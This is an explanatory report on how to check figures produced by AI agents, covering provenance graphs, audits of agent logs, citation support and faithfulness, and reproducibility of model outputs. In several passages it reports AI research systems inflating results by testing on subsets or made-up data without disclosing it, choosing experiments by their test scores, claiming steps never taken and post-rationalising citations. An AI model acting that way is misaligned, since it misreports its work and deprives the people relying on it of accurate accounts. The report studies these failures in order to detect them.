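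Training an agent only to get right answers may make it keep worse records, which is a risk for anyone buying one. In the training results, the model had a grounding rate of 85.29% before the last stage. When the researchers then rewarded it only for correct final answers, the rate fell to 76.46%, and its task score fell as well.

### Building the links from outside: LEDGER

An agency that buys its agent from a supplier may be unable to add VeriGraph's commands. In *LEDGER*, Kim, Miao and Liu (2026) describe a program that runs beside an unmodified agent and builds a graph from what it observes. They tested it with Codex, OpenAI's coding agent.

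LEDGER keeps the captured records separate from the graph. Ordinary software copies the transcript, sorts it into items such as messages, tool calls and results, and links each item to the original. A language model then groups these records into steps and phases and draws links between them. The agency's run could include all six types of link. The official's request *frames* the query, and a first look at the register's columns *informs* it. The code *uses* the extract and *produces* 0.184. If the agent then counts the rows to make sure none are missing, the extract is *checked_by* that count. Finally, 0.184 *supports* the sentence.

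The link for checks is LEDGER's most useful addition, because it lets a reader see what a check covered. In one of the two case studies, Codex added a function to a software library and reported only that its tests had passed. The graph showed two rounds of testing. The first covered the function's normal behaviour. The agent then looked at how the library handles missing items, changed its code and tested that as well.

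The other case study used hourly measurements of air pollution. The agent's first script failed because it needed optional software that wasn't installed. LEDGER linked the failure to the repair, the successful second run and the checks on the finished tables and plot. A reviewer could trace the reported daily pattern back to the source file and still see the failed attempt.

Kim and colleagues offer the graph as an aid to review and acknowledge that it can be incomplete, unstable or wrong, because a model decides which records belong together and what connects them. Processing the same run twice might produce different graphs. The researchers have not measured how often the links are right, so the only evidence is two successful case studies. A cautious reader would use the graph to find the relevant records and then rely on the records themselves.

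### Whether logs help an auditor to find faults

All of this assumes that someone with a log will catch mistakes that a reader of the finished report would miss. Luo, Kasirzadeh and Shah (2025), in *The More You Automate, the Less You See*, tested that assumption on AI systems that do machine-learning research and write papers about it.

One experiment tested two AI research systems on data in which some labels had secretly been made wrong, so no honest method should have scored much above 70% or 80%, depending on the run. One system, The AI Scientist v2, reported 100% in three of its 20 runs. It had tested its method on a small part of the data or on data it had made up, and the finished papers sometimes didn't disclose this. The other system, Agent Laboratory, did something similar in two runs. Its logs recorded the reason, which was to speed up training or prototyping, but neither paper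 mentioned the change.

They then asked an AI auditor, Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash, to look for four faults: choosing unsuitable tests, letting test data leak into training, misusing measures of success, and running several experiments but reporting only the best. For each fault, they assembled 200 cases, half of which had it. Some faults rarely or never occurred naturally, so the researchers planted them. To create a leak, for example, they changed the code so that the training data included the test data, and altered the logs to match. The auditor judged each case twice, once from the paper alone and once from the paper, logs and code.

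| Fault | Right, paper alone | Right, with logs and code | False alarms, paper alone | False alarms, with logs and code |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unsuitable tests | 57.5% | 72.5% | 52.0% | 42.0% |
| Leaked test data | 45.5% | 80.0% | 56.0% | 22.0% |
| Misused measures | 49.0% | 73.5% | 44.0% | 29.0% |
| Only the best reported | 53.5% | 70.0% | 25.0% | 27.0% |
| Overall | 51.4% | 74.0% | 44.3% | 30.0% |

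Half the cases had the fault, so random guessing would have scored 50%. The auditor did hardly better than that when it had only the paper. The logs and code helped most with leaked data, where the evidence is often a line or two of code.

The test was easier than real life in one way, because the researchers changed the logs to match the code, so the logs recorded the planted faults. Luo and colleagues acknowledge that their methods may not catch misconduct that never reaches the logs. The auditor also knew which fault to look for in each case and had rules for detecting it. Because it received the logs and the code together, the results don't show how much either would have helped alone.

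An accuracy of 74% is still too low for the auditor to work without people. If 50 of 1,000 reports had a fault, the auditor would, at the overall rates, find about 39 of them (78.3%) and raise false alarms about 285 of the 950 sound reports. Only about one in eight of its warnings would be right. Newer models may do much better than one from early 2025, but the log will do little for the committee member unless someone competent reads it.

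### Failures and how they show

The agent can miscopy a number after a tool has returned it. If event 5 contains 0.184 and the agent writes 14.8%, a person or a simple program can catch the error by comparing the two. But the program has to compare the agent's sentence with the right output, because a search through all the agent's files would fail to flag most of the misattributed numbers that Alfaqeeh and colleagues describe.

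An out-of-date value is harder to spot than a miscopied one. Suppose the agent calculates 18.4%, then removes some duplicate cases and gets 17.9%, but leaves the first figure in its answer. A quick search of the log will find 18.4%. A reader can detect the mistake from the timestamps, because the matching output comes before the last change to the data.

The log that an agency hands over may leave out discarded attempts. Suppose the agent first answered 7.3%, and the official asked again in a new conversation and kept only the second log. The first run is missing even though the second log is complete and its hash chain is intact. The missing run would show up elsewhere, perhaps as an extra query in the database's records or, if the software numbers every run, as a gap in the numbering. VeriGraph's final graph also omits discarded work, because it keeps only the nodes behind the chosen answer.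 An agency that uses it should keep the full log as well.

An agent can also discard results itself, with no official involved. Luo and colleagues gave The AI Scientist v2 five finished experiments and let it choose which to take forward. They had rearranged the results so that the experiment with the worst scores during development had the best score on the final test. The system chose that experiment in 49% of trials, but it never chose the one with the worst development scores when the test scores agreed with them. Someone who read only about the chosen experiment wouldn't know that the other four existed. A full log would contain all five, so the reader could ask why the agent picked that one.

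Steps taken outside the log are the hardest to find. Before the run, an official might open the extract in a spreadsheet, delete 300 cases that look wrong and give the agent the rest. The log would be accurate, but event 3 would have 21,700 rows while the register has 22,000, and the fingerprints of the two files would differ. If nobody kept the original file, there would be nothing to compare the agent's file with. The log can also miss some of the agent's own steps. Kim and colleagues found that the alerts Codex sends during a run may not cover every tool, so they also keep the complete transcript.

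Models also sometimes report steps they never took. If the agent reports checking the register for duplicates, the log should contain a query for them, and the reader should look for it.

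## Citing the sources of the number

Most people who read the agency's sentence about 18.4% will never see the log behind it. At best they will see a link or a footnote. A citation is quick to check, but a reader has to confirm both that the source exists and that it supports the number. A reader who wants to know where the number came from also has to confirm that the model used the source.

### How a citation gets attached

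In the usual sequence Google describes, a Gemini model decides whether a search would help, writes one or more queries, processes the results and composes an answer. The software returns the answer with a list of web sources and links each stretch of text, identified by its start and end positions, to entries in that list.

Anthropic, which makes Claude, offers a similar feature for documents the user supplies. Its software splits the documents into sentences and passes them to the model with the question, and the model cites particular sentences as it writes. The software extracts the quoted text itself, so Anthropic's *Citations* can guarantee that every citation points to a real place in the documents. Like the stable identifiers in the FRC's board-minutes example, this takes a reviewer straight to the passage, but the passage may not support the claim.

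Other systems write the answer first and look for sources afterwards. Wallat, Heuss and colleagues (2024), in *Correctness is not Faithfulness in RAG Attributions*, point out that such citations can't reflect how the model reached its answer. (RAG, or retrieval-augmented generation, means answering with the help of retrieved passages.)

### References that did not exist

In 2025, Deloitte's Australian firm used AI tools to finish the citations in a report whose analysis was already complete. The Department of Employment and Workplace Relations (DEWR) had commissioned the firm to review the system that penalizes jobseekers who miss their obligations, and Deloitte delivered its final report in July. Chris Rudge, a welfare law researcher at Sydney University, noticed false references and alerted the media, according to Fortune (2025).

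A journalist sent the department the details on 22 August. The correspondence released by DEWR (2025) shows that the report cited two books by Lisa Burton Crawford, one of them on five pages. She confirmed that neither existed, although she had written blog posts with similar titles. An article attributed to Carolyn Adams didn't seem to exist either. A fourth reference gave the wrong title for a real article by Terry Carney.

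Deloitte explained the errors in a letter released by the Department of Finance (2025). Staff had given AI tools the full source list and the draft citations and asked them to complete the citations according to a style guide. They had also used AI to shorten a court case summary. Staff reviewed the output and corrected some errors but missed others.

DEWR made three demands in September:

1. Deloitte had to supply corrected documents and a publishable statement of what it had changed and how it had verified the references.
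2. It had to correct its letter to the Department of Finance. The letter claimed that DEWR had been told the cause of the errors, but DEWR replied that nobody had told it that generative AI was responsible.
3. It had to repay the final instalment of its fee, A$97,587.11.

Deloitte sent a corrected report on 26 September that revised the references and the court summary and disclosed the use of a language model in the technical work. Deloitte stood by its findings. In October its chief executive apologised and accepted that "appropriate review and oversight processes were not followed" (Deloitte, 2025).

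A finding with an invented source could still be right. *Deep FinResearch Bench* (2026), a test of AI investment research, includes a report that correctly gave the price of Synopsys's acquisition of Ansys as $35 billion. The report cited a web page that the researchers could not find, even in an internet archive, so a reader would need another source to confirm the price.

### Citation precision and recall

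Citation precision is the share of citations that support the sentence they are attached to. Citation recall is the share of sentences needing a source that have a supporting citation.

Suppose the benefits agency's agent writes ten factual sentences with nine citations. A reviewer opens all nine sources and finds that six support the sentences citing them, each a different sentence. Precision is 6/9, or 67%, and recall is 6/10, or 60%. If the agent deleted the other three citations, precision would rise to 100% but recall would stay at 60%.

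Neither measure shows whether the important sentence has a source. Wallat and colleagues give the example of a question about how long Gabby, a character in *The Choice*, was in a coma. The answer has five citations for the words "novel" and "the choice", and none for "three months". Similarly, the agency's agent could cite sources for every sentence about its history and none for the 18.4% figure.

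Grading instructions also differ on partial support. *DEEPRUBRIC* (2026) counts a source as relevant if it supports some key points of the sentence, while *CompareDR* (2026) allows only partial credit for a source that supports one component. A page that contained the 2025 mean but not the 2024 mean would get full credit towards precision only under the first rule, so precision scores computed under different rules may not be comparable.

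### Citing a number that is not in the source

Suppose the agency's annual report contains a table with the two means, 50.0 and 59.2 days, and the agent cites it for the 18.4%. A reader who searches the report for "18.4" will find nothing. The citation supports the two means, but someone has to do the subtraction and division to confirm the percentage. A program that only searched the report for the number would reject this correct claim, while one that only checked whether the page was about processing times would also accept an incorrect figure such as 14.8%.

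Derived numbers are common in financial work. In Zhu and colleagues' test, 661 of the 2,306 fields in the reference answers come from a formula. To check a computed claim, their scoring program compares the digits of each input with its source and reruns the agent's formula. It also checks that each input matches the right concept, period and scope.

The agency can let a person make a similar check by writing "up 18.4%, from a mean of 50.0 days to 59.2 days" and citing the table for the two means. It could also cite the database query. *DataSTORM* (2026) describes an agent that writes reports from large databases and cites the queries behind its numbers. One of its authors checked 50 such claims. The query retrieved the right data for 94% of them, and the author was unsure about the rest. But only 86% of the numbers correctly reflected the query's result, and 10% did not. Even when the query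 is correct, its result still needs to be compared with the sentence.

### What to check when the source contains the number

Finding the same digits in the source isn't enough, because they may refer to a different quantity. Alfaqeeh and colleagues found an AI-written paper that reported an overhead multiplier of 1.57, but the matching value in the agent's files was a timer reading of 1.57 seconds.

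The unit may not be printed beside the number. Zhu and colleagues report that Claude Opus 5.5 read a column of deferred pay at JPMorgan as thousands of dollars and turned $542 into "$0.54 million". US filings of investment managers' holdings gave values in thousands of dollars until 3 January 2023 and have given them in dollars since, so a reader needs the filing date to interpret them. The agency's reader should check whether "days" means calendar days or working days.

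A number can come from the wrong period even when the company and the item are right. When asked for Microsoft's current portion of long-term debt at the end of fiscal 2026, DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash gave $7,832 million, from a first-quarter filing. The correct figure was $9,227 million.

A reader also has to check which population the number covers. In the Point72 case, the number in the filing covered one firm, not the whole group. If the agency's table left out withdrawn cases, it would not support 18.4%.

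Revised sources are harder to cite because a newer document doesn't always replace the older one. One type of amendment to an investment manager's filing replaces the earlier list of holdings, while another adds to it. For a statistical series, the citation should include the edition or the date of access, and a comparison between two years should take both figures from the same edition. If the agency later corrected its 2024 mean, an AI agent that took the 2024 figure from an old report and the 2025 figure from a new one could cite both accurately and still miscalculate the change.

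Rounding limits how precisely a reader can confirm a computed figure. A printed mean of 50.0 could be anything from 49.95 to 50.05, and 59.2 could be anything from 59.15 to 59.25. The increase therefore lies between these limits:

(59.15 − 50.05) / 50.05 = 18.2%

(59.25 − 49.95) / 49.95 = 18.6%

The table is consistent with 18.4% but can't confirm the last digit. If it listed only whole days, 50 and 59, the reader would get 18.0% and might wrongly suspect a mistake.

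The last check is whether the source took the number from somewhere else. A press release, a newspaper article and a briefing may all repeat a figure from the same annual report. An agent that cites all three has only one piece of evidence, and an error in the annual report would appear in every one. The reader should trace the figure back to its first publication, which is also where the definition and any later correction are most likely to be.

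### How often the citations hold up

Alfaqeeh and colleagues note that a 2023 audit of commercial AI search engines found that citations fully supported only about half of the generated sentences. Research agents later did better on some tests. *Detecting and Correcting Reference Hallucinations in Commercial LLMs and Deep Research Agents* (2026) reports that citation accuracy on *DeepResearch Bench* (2025) ranged from 78% for OpenAI's research agent to 94% for Claude with search.

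Onweller, Lumer and colleagues at the accounting firm PwC used a stricter test in *Cited but Not Verified* (2026). They gave 14 models research questions from a set of 130. For each cited sentence, software tested whether the link opened, and a language model then judged whether the page was on the right topic and whether it supported the facts in the sentence.

For the 11 commercial models, at least 94% of links worked and at least 80% of pages were relevant. But the pages supported the facts in only 39% (GPT-5 Mini) to 77% (Claude Opus 4.5) of cases. So a reader who opens a link and sees a page on the right topic has learned little about whether the page supports the number.

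Some of the failures may come from how the researchers assigned citations to sentences. If a citation came at the end of a passage, their software applied it to all the uncited sentences before it, even if the agent meant it to cover only the last one. The judge also failed any sentence it was uncertain about.

When Onweller and colleagues raised the limit on tool calls from 2 to 150 for two of the models, the share of supported facts fell from 79% to 17% for GPT-5.4 and from 80% to 58% for Claude Opus 4.6. The researchers attribute this to information overload, but it's also possible that an agent with more material makes more specific claims, which are easier to get wrong. Either way, a long list of sources is no reason to trust a report more.

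Those models are no longer the latest. Zhu and colleagues tested newer ones, and only on numerical claims about company filings:

| | Digits and arithmetic match the source | Number refers to what the claim states | Cited source supports the claim | Cited source supports the claim, investment managers' holdings only |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 99.0% | 93.8% | 92.4% | 79.4% |
| GPT-6 Astra | 98.8% | 94.7% | 93.2% | 80.4% |
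| DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash | 95.2% | 84.6% | 78.1% | 57.3% |

The agents searched a fixed collection of filings, so these rates may not apply to the open web. The rates also exclude claims that the scoring program couldn't match to a known fact, which were 37% of Claude's claims and 4% of GPT's. The researchers raised Claude's score in the second column from 70.8% to 93.8% by fixing faults in the scoring program, without changing any of Claude's answers. Anyone who quotes an automated citation score should find out whether people have checked the scoring program.

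Most reports can need correction even when the sources they cite support most of their claims. *DealsFlow* (2026) describes an agent that assesses start-ups for investors. Two reviewers checked 240 cited claims in 20 of its reports and found that the sources fully supported 84.2%. Yet 14 of the 20 reports needed at least one correction, most often because a claim was overstated or only partly supported.

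Checking the citations with another model helps but misses many misattributed numbers. Alfaqeeh and colleagues gave Claude Opus 5.5 the same evidence and written guide as their human annotators. It accepted 95% of the properly supported claims, but also 19 of the 53 unsupported ones. In all 19, the value was in the agent's files but belonged to something else.

### Whether the model used the source

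All these measurements concern citation support, which means that the source contains what the claim states. Citation faithfulness also requires that the model used the source to produce the claim. If a model recalls 59.2 days from training, then finds the annual report in its search results and cites it, the report supports the number, but the citation is unfaithful because the model didn't get the number from the report.

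A committee member who only wants to know whether the mean was 59.2 days can check the table and ignore whether the agent read the number there or recalled it from memory. The difference matters when the agency offers the citation as an account of how the number was derived. It also affects how far to trust the agent's next answer, since a model that relies on memory may repeat an old value after the agency has revised the table.

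Wallat and colleagues propose two conditions for a faithful citation. Adding irrelevant documents should not change the citation if the answer stays the same. Altering the relevant information in the cited document should make the model change its answer or get it from another source.

The researchers tested the first condition on Command R+, a model trained to answer with citations. The model answered questions from five Wikipedia passages. They took a short cited phrase from each answer, typically two to four words or word fragments, added it to the end of a different passage, and asked the question again. When the phrase reappeared in the new answer, they checked whether the model now cited the altered passage for it.

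| Passage that received the phrase | Model cited it |
|---|---|
| A random passage | 12% |
| A passage the model had judged relevant but not cited | 57% |
| A passage it had cited for something else | 55% |

Wallat and colleagues interpret this as post-rationalisation, in which a model arrives at an answer first and then selects a passage that seems to match.

*Attributable Post-Rationalization in RAG Citations* (Khan and Bhuyan, 2026) repeated the test on a smaller model, Qwen2.5-7B, and added a control with nothing planted. In one case the model correctly answered that Heath Ledger played the Joker in *The Dark Knight* and cited the article on Ledger. After the researchers added "Heath Ledger plays the" to the plot summary of a Batman cartoon, the model gave the same answer but cited the cartoon, even though the Ledger article was still available.

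This happened for 9 to 15% of cited sentences on three Wikipedia-based question sets, and for 3% on a set based on other web pages. The control mattered most for passages that the model had already cited for something else. Counting any citation of such a passage gave a rate of 79 to 90%, but the rate without the planted words was 100%, because the researchers had chosen passages that the answer already cited. They also tested three agents that other developers had trained to search by rewarding them for correct answers, and none cited more faithfully than the original model.

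Khan and Bhuyan acknowledge that once the words are in the cartoon summary, a model that cites it may instead be following the instruction to answer from the passages. The test shows that a few matching words can lead a model to cite a passage, but it doesn't prove that the answer came from memory.

Abbas, Zia and Windridge (2026) give more direct evidence in *Cited but Unused* by testing the second condition. They replaced a value, usually a date, with a false one everywhere in the retrieved passages and asked the question again. A model that gave the false value had used the passages, and one that gave the original had relied on memory. Across six fairly small models, between 1.2% and 15.7% of the answers the researchers could classify came from memory. In the four larger models, 89 to 100% of the answers from memory still had a citation.

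An automated support checker did no better than chance at telling the two kinds of answer apart. It failed to detect that the cited passages now contained a different value from the answer, which a person comparing the digits would notice. In ordinary use, however, the passage would contain the correct value, so even a perfect check of support couldn't show whether the model had used it.

### Citing tool results with TRACER

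An agent can also cite the results of its own tool calls. In *TRACER* (Yu, Jia and colleagues, 2026), a model that answers questions about images writes a record for every sentence of its answer. The record identifies a tool call, the part of the result that supports the sentence, and how the sentence relates to that part: quotation, compression (a faithful summary) or inference. For the agency's figure, "The 2025 mean was 59.2 days" would be a quotation from the code's output, and "Decisions took longer in 2025" would be an inference from the two means.

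VeriGraph's software fills in the linked values, whereas TRACER's model writes the whole record. A verifier then checks that the tool call took place, that the cited evidence is in the call's result, and that the evidence supports the sentence in the way described in the record. During training, the model received no reward if any record failed these checks, even if its answer was right.

On 2,550 test questions, the trained TRACER model answered 78.2% correctly, and 93.6% of its answers passed the traceability test. A version trained to use tools without these records answered 70.9% correctly and made 4,949 tool calls, compared with TRACER's 3,486. Requiring citations therefore didn't make the answers less accurate. Another language model did part of the checking, so the traceability score may reflect that model's mistakes.

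Yu and colleagues state that verifying the records "does not prove that the model internally used the evidence causally". TRACER shows that a tool result supports a sentence, but the model could still have produced that sentence from memory.

The agency could use Abbas and colleagues' method to test this for its own figure. It would change the 2025 mean from 59.2 to 61.7 days in a test copy of the annual report and ask the agent the same question in a new conversation, with no access to the register. An agent that used the table should report a rise of 23.4%. If it still reports 18.4%, it got the figure from somewhere else. The false value should be plausible, because Abbas and colleagues found that models relied on memory more often when the replacement date was further from the true one. The result would apply only to that run, as it would if an auditor watched the agent at work.

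## Running the calculation again

People use "reproducing the figure" for two different tests. An official can rerun the agent's saved query and code on the saved data, or ask the agent the original question again.

Running the saved code shows which data and which calculation produced the number. If it returns 18.4% from the copy of the register that the agent read, the committee member knows that the number follows from those records and that formula. Asking the agent again shows how consistently it handles the request, which matters to anyone relying on its next answer. If it answers 7.3% because it has used the medians, 18.4% is still the correct result of the saved code. If it answers 18.4% again, it may have repeated a mistake. In Matter of Weber, the expert could not recall his prompt, so the judge could only put his own questions to Copilot.

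### Reproducible Analytical Pipelines

British government analysts already have a method for making figures easy to rerun, called Reproducible Analytical Pipelines (RAP). In a RAP, analysts write the whole analysis as code, from reading the data to producing the final table, with as few manual steps as possible. Two parts of government developed RAP in 2017, according to the *Reproducible Analytical Pipelines (RAP) strategy* (2022) from the Analysis Function, which supports analysts across the civil service.

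The Analysis Function's *Reproducible Analytical Pipelines (RAP)* lists minimum requirements that include open-source software, review by a colleague, and version control software, which keeps every past version of the code. Analysts must also document any manual step they can't avoid. For example, an official who deleted 300 odd-looking cases in a spreadsheet before the run would have to record the deletion. Guidance from the Office for National Statistics describes the "gold standard" as a pipeline that another analyst could reproduce with only the code, documentation and data.

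The 2022 strategy found that leaders and analysts considered RAP too burdensome for one-off requests and underestimated the risks of doing such work without it. The official's question to the agent was a one-off request, but the agent had to write code to answer it, so the agency only has to save that code and have someone review it.

The rerun starts from the agent's Python code, which meets the open-source requirement. A commercial language model would not meet it, but the rerun doesn't use the model.

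### The rerun, step by step

For the 18.4%, the agency would do the following.

1. **Save the data with a fingerprint.** The agency stores the register as it stood on 15 January 2026, sorted by case number. Sorting matters because a database can return the same rows in a different order, which would change the fingerprint.
2. **Save the code.** This means the query and the few lines that calculate the means and the percentage, copied from the log and not retyped. If the agent removed duplicates or converted dates first, the agency saves that code too.
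3. **Record software versions and random seeds.** An update to a package might change how it treats a blank duration, for instance by skipping it instead of counting it as zero. A seed is the starting number from which a program generates its random numbers, so the same seed gives the same sequence. The 18.4% involves no chance, but if the agent had drawn 2,000 cases at random to save time, nobody could draw the same cases without the seed.
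4. **Record the model version and the prompts.** The rerun doesn't need these. The agency keeps them in case someone wants to ask the agent again, or to know whether the wording of the request led it to the mean.
5. **Rerun on a clean machine.** A colleague installs the recorded software on a computer that holds nothing else from the original run. On the old machine, the code could quietly pick up a file left over from an earlier attempt.
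6. **Compare the results within a tolerance fixed beforehand.** The agency might require identical case counts and means within 0.01 day of the originals, which together guarantee a percentage that rounds to 18.4%. It shouldn't insist that every decimal place match, because different computers can round the last ones differently. An official who sets the tolerance after seeing a result of 18.9% may decide that half a point is close enough.

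### When the database has changed

Suppose a colleague skips the saved copy and runs the query on the live register on 3 March.

| | Saved copy, 15 January | Live register, 3 March |
|---|---|---|
| Cases closed in 2024 | 10,000 | 10,000 |
| Cases closed in 2025 | 12,000 | 12,200 |
| Mean duration, 2024 | 50.0 days | 50.0 days |
| Mean duration, 2025 | 59.2 days | 60.0 days |
| Increase | 18.4% | 20.0% |

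The rerun does not reproduce the original figure, and the difference in case counts points to the data. A regional office had been late in entering 200 cases that it closed in December, which had taken 108 days on average. The colleague finds that the fingerprints of the two files differ, then runs the code on the saved copy and gets 18.4%, so the code is sound and the data have changed. The agency can defend 18.4% as the correct figure for 15 January, but it should publish 20.0% as a revision.

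Without the saved copy, the colleague could not tell a late entry from an error in the original run. A database specialist could rebuild the January version if the register kept a history of every change, but many databases don't. Government analysts told the Analysis Function that they had been unable to reproduce their own work because the data changed frequently. The Analysis Function's strategy notes that analysts can't repeat an earlier analysis if nobody has kept versions of the source data.

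### Why the agent may answer differently

A language model produces text one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. It calculates a score for every possible next token and normally draws one at random, favouring those with high scores. A setting called temperature controls how random the draw is. At zero, the model always takes the token with the highest score, so the same question should get the same answer every time.

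Running the same calculation again often gives a different number, because computers round. Imagine a computer that keeps only three digits. If it adds 0.4 to 100, it gets 100.4, which it rounds to 100, and adding a second 0.4 gives 100 again. If it adds the two small numbers first, it gets 0.8, and 100 + 0.8 rounds to 101, so the order of the additions changes the total. Real chips keep more digits, but a model adds very long lists of numbers, and the chip splits each list into parts that it adds at the same time.

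The way the software splits up its additions can depend on other users' requests. A company that runs a model for many users processes their requests in batches, and the software picks the fastest way of adding for each batch size. The same question may therefore produce slightly different token scores at busy and quiet times. If two tokens are almost tied, this difference can change which one the model picks, and the model then builds the rest of its answer on that token.

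Horace He and colleagues published an experiment on this in September 2025 in *Connectionism*, the research series of the AI company Thinking Machines. They set the temperature to zero and sent a large Qwen model the prompt "Tell me about Richard Feynman" 1,000 times. They got 80 different answers, the most common of which appeared 78 times, according to Nowrin's lecture slides on the work, *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference*. All the answers were identical for the first 102 tokens. At the 103rd, 992 answers had one token and eight had another, according to Chugh's *Batch-Invariant Kernels*.

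The remedy was to make the software add numbers in the same order regardless of batch size. All 1,000 answers were then identical, but the model ran more slowly. In one test, a job that had taken 26 seconds took 42, according to a forum summary of *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference*.

Repeated runs can give different answers mainly because server load changes, according to the Thinking Machines post that Willison (2025) quotes. Many people had blamed parallel processors for finishing their parts of a sum in an unpredictable order. Later evidence supports the post's explanation. Nagisettygari and Sindiramutty (2026), in *How Much Determinism Can Fine-Tuning Buy?*, ran a small model on the same texts twice, one text at a time, and found no differences. When they processed the texts in batches of 32, the model's preferred token changed in 62 of 32,640 places. In all 62, the top two tokens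 had been nearly tied. At that rate, a 1,000-token answer would contain about two such places, and one is enough to change the rest of the answer.

In the test, the changes disappeared when the model calculated with more digits, which took roughly twice as much memory and computation. Batching made no difference for texts of certain lengths. A supplier that tested only one of those lengths could honestly report that its model always gives the same answer.

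Developers have since been trying to reduce the slowdown that comes with consistent answers. vLLM and SGLang, two widely used programs for running models, adopted the Thinking Machines approach. But *LLM-42* (2026) reports that a single request for a repeatable answer could force everyone's requests through the slower method, which cut total output by 56%. In November, *Detent* (Xin, Feng and colleagues, 2026) reported that changing only the load on SGLang changed its answers to 33 of 1,319 school mathematics problems. The two programs' repeatable modes took between 1.67 and 10.3 times as long per token as their normal ones. Detent's own method, which fixes only the choices that depend on the batch, took 1.04 to 1.17 times as long. Its guarantee holds as long as the hardware, software version and settings stay the same.

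The benefits agency could use these methods if it ran an open model on its own computers. With a commercial model, the agency depends on the supplier. OpenAI lets users of some models set a seed. As *The Token Not Taken* (2026) explains, a seed fixes the random draw but not the effects of batching. OpenAI promises only a best effort in *Create chat completion* and warns that "Determinism is not guaranteed". With some recent models, users can't switch off the random draw. In *Using GPT-6*, OpenAI tells them to remove the temperature setting whenever the model reasons before answering, which GPT-6 Astra always does. Anthropic removed the setting from the version of its interface dated 21 October 2026.

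Research that relies on commercial models has proved difficult to repeat. In *Reflections on the Reproducibility of Commercial LLM Performance in Empirical Software Engineering*, Angermeir, Amougou and colleagues (2025) tried to repeat 18 published studies that used OpenAI's models. They could run only five and fully reproduced none.

If the committee member wants to know how consistent the agent is, the agency should ask the question many times, each time in a new conversation, and report all the answers, because one more answer proves very little, whether or not it matches the original.

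### When the supplier has withdrawn the model

Commercial models are often available for only a year or two. Requests to a retired Claude model fail, according to Anthropic's *Model deprecations*, and the company promises at least 60 days' notice before retiring a public model. It retired Claude Sonnet 4.5 on 30 November 2026. OpenAI usually gives at least six months' notice and will shut down GPT-5 and o3 on 11 December.

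If the benefits agency's agent ran on Claude Sonnet 4.5 in January, the agency can no longer ask that model the same question through Anthropic's own service. Asking a newer model would only show how the newer model answers. But the agency can still run the saved code, so it can check the 18.4% figure as easily as before.

An agency can't plan on having access to a model after its developer retires it, though this is sometimes possible. Some cloud companies that resell Claude set their own retirement dates, and OpenAI sometimes sells dedicated access after a shutdown. Anthropic has promised to preserve its old models' parameters and hopes to make past models available again. When an agency receives notice of a retirement, it should run any repeat tests it may need and keep the answers. If the model is open, the agency can also keep a copy of it.

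### When the model's judgements are the data

So far the model has only written code. In other pipelines, it reads the records, and its output becomes part of the data. Suppose the register didn't mark withdrawals, so the agency had a model read the closing note on each of the 22,000 cases and label it "withdrawn" or "decided". The 26.8% increase, which excludes withdrawals, would then depend on those labels.

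The agency should store each label with the case number, the text of the note, the prompt and the model version. Rerunning the calculation from the stored labels then gives the same percentage. If the model labeled all the notes again, it might label some borderline cases differently, so a small change in the percentage would not mean that anyone had miscalculated.

Rerunning the calculation with stored labels repeats any mistakes in them, so people also have to check a sample of the labels by hand. If the model mislabelled 200 of the 2,000 withdrawals in 2025 as decisions and made no mistakes for 2024, the 2025 mean for decided cases would be (690,400 + 2,000) / 10,200, or 67.9 days instead of 69.0, and the increase would be 24.7%. An official who checked only the cases labelled "withdrawn" would find nothing wrong, because the mistakes are all among the 10,200 labelled "decided". A random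 sample of 300 of those 10,200 should contain about six mistakes.

The agency should sample each year separately, because errors distort a comparison more when they are uneven across the years. If the model had missed a tenth of the withdrawals in both years, the increase would be 25.8%, which is closer to the correct figure. Checkers should also choose their own label before they see the model's, or they may just agree with it.

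### Replaying the record with "Actions with Receipts"

A rerun can show that the saved code produces 18.4%, but not that the sentence the committee member received came from running that code. Someone could have pasted the sentence from a different conversation, with a valid log and citation attached.

*Actions with Receipts* (Hu, Hu and colleagues, 2026) describes a way to detect this. For each claim, the agent's software creates a receipt that records the claim's exact position in the answer, the source passage, the version of the source, and a fingerprint of all the steps up to the answer. A second fingerprint covers all four, so moving a claim to another run causes a mismatch.

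To replay a run, a program loads the stored record, recalculates the fingerprints and checks that the quoted passages match the source. Replay doesn't call the model, so it still works after the supplier has withdrawn the model. In the researchers' tests, it took about a thousandth of a second per run. Running the agent again, which they treat as a separate check, took 17 seconds.

The researchers tested the receipts by making 1,280 swaps, such as giving a claim the evidence from another run or a different version of its source. The receipts detected 1,275 of the swaps and wrongly rejected about 0.3% of genuine records. For swaps that moved a claim, receipts detected 99%, compared with 18% for ordinary citations kept alongside a separate log.

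As with a hash chain, replay depends on software that recorded the run accurately. An intact receipt doesn't mean the source supports the claim. In 16 trials, the researchers wrote misleading claims that shared many words with their sources. Every receipt was valid, and a simple word-matching test of support accepted all 16 claims. A stricter test, run on a separate set of 384 claim-passage pairs, accepted 7% of the unsupported claims.

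Every record passed their basic replay test, but that test was also easy. In each of the 128 cases, the "claim" was the title of the search's top-ranked document, so the agent had nothing to calculate. For the 18.4%, replay could confirm that the sentence belongs to the 15 January run and that nobody has altered the record since, but only a rerun could confirm the two mean values.

### Results that anyone can check without a history

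Some results need no account of their derivation. On 20 November 2026, Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, an 1859 conjecture about how the prime numbers are distributed. Alpöge found it with Claude, according to *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math's most famous problem* (Understanding AI, 2026). The proof is 17 million lines of Lean, a language in which a computer checks every step. *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026), from the Lean and Mathlib communities, certified it as correct the next day, after several independent checks.

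Anyone who doubts the proof can run the checker on the file. They don't need the prompts, the failed attempts or access to the same model, because a machine-checked proof contains every step from the axioms to the conclusion. People still have to confirm that the statement at the top of the file is the Riemann hypothesis and not an easier statement.

A small part of the agency's figure can be checked by arithmetic or proof. Anyone can check that 9.2 divided by 50.0 is 0.184, and a programmer could write a Lean proof that the agency's code correctly calculates the mean of any list of durations. But a proof can't establish that the list is complete. If a regional office never entered its 2025 cases in the register, the code would still return 18.4% and the proof would still pass the checker. The agency would also have to decide whether to include withdrawn applications in a figure about how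 long decisions take.

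## Checking whether other defensible choices change the number

The 26.8% rise without withdrawn applications comes from subtracting those cases, which took 10 days on average, from each year's total:

2024: (500,000 − 1,000 × 10) / 9,000 = 54.44 days

2025: (710,400 − 2,000 × 10) / 10,000 = 69.04 days

(69.04 − 54.44) / 54.44 = 26.8%

Withdrawals lower both means, but they lower the 2025 mean more because there were twice as many that year. Comparing the medians of all cases gives a third result, (44 − 41) / 41, or 7.3%.

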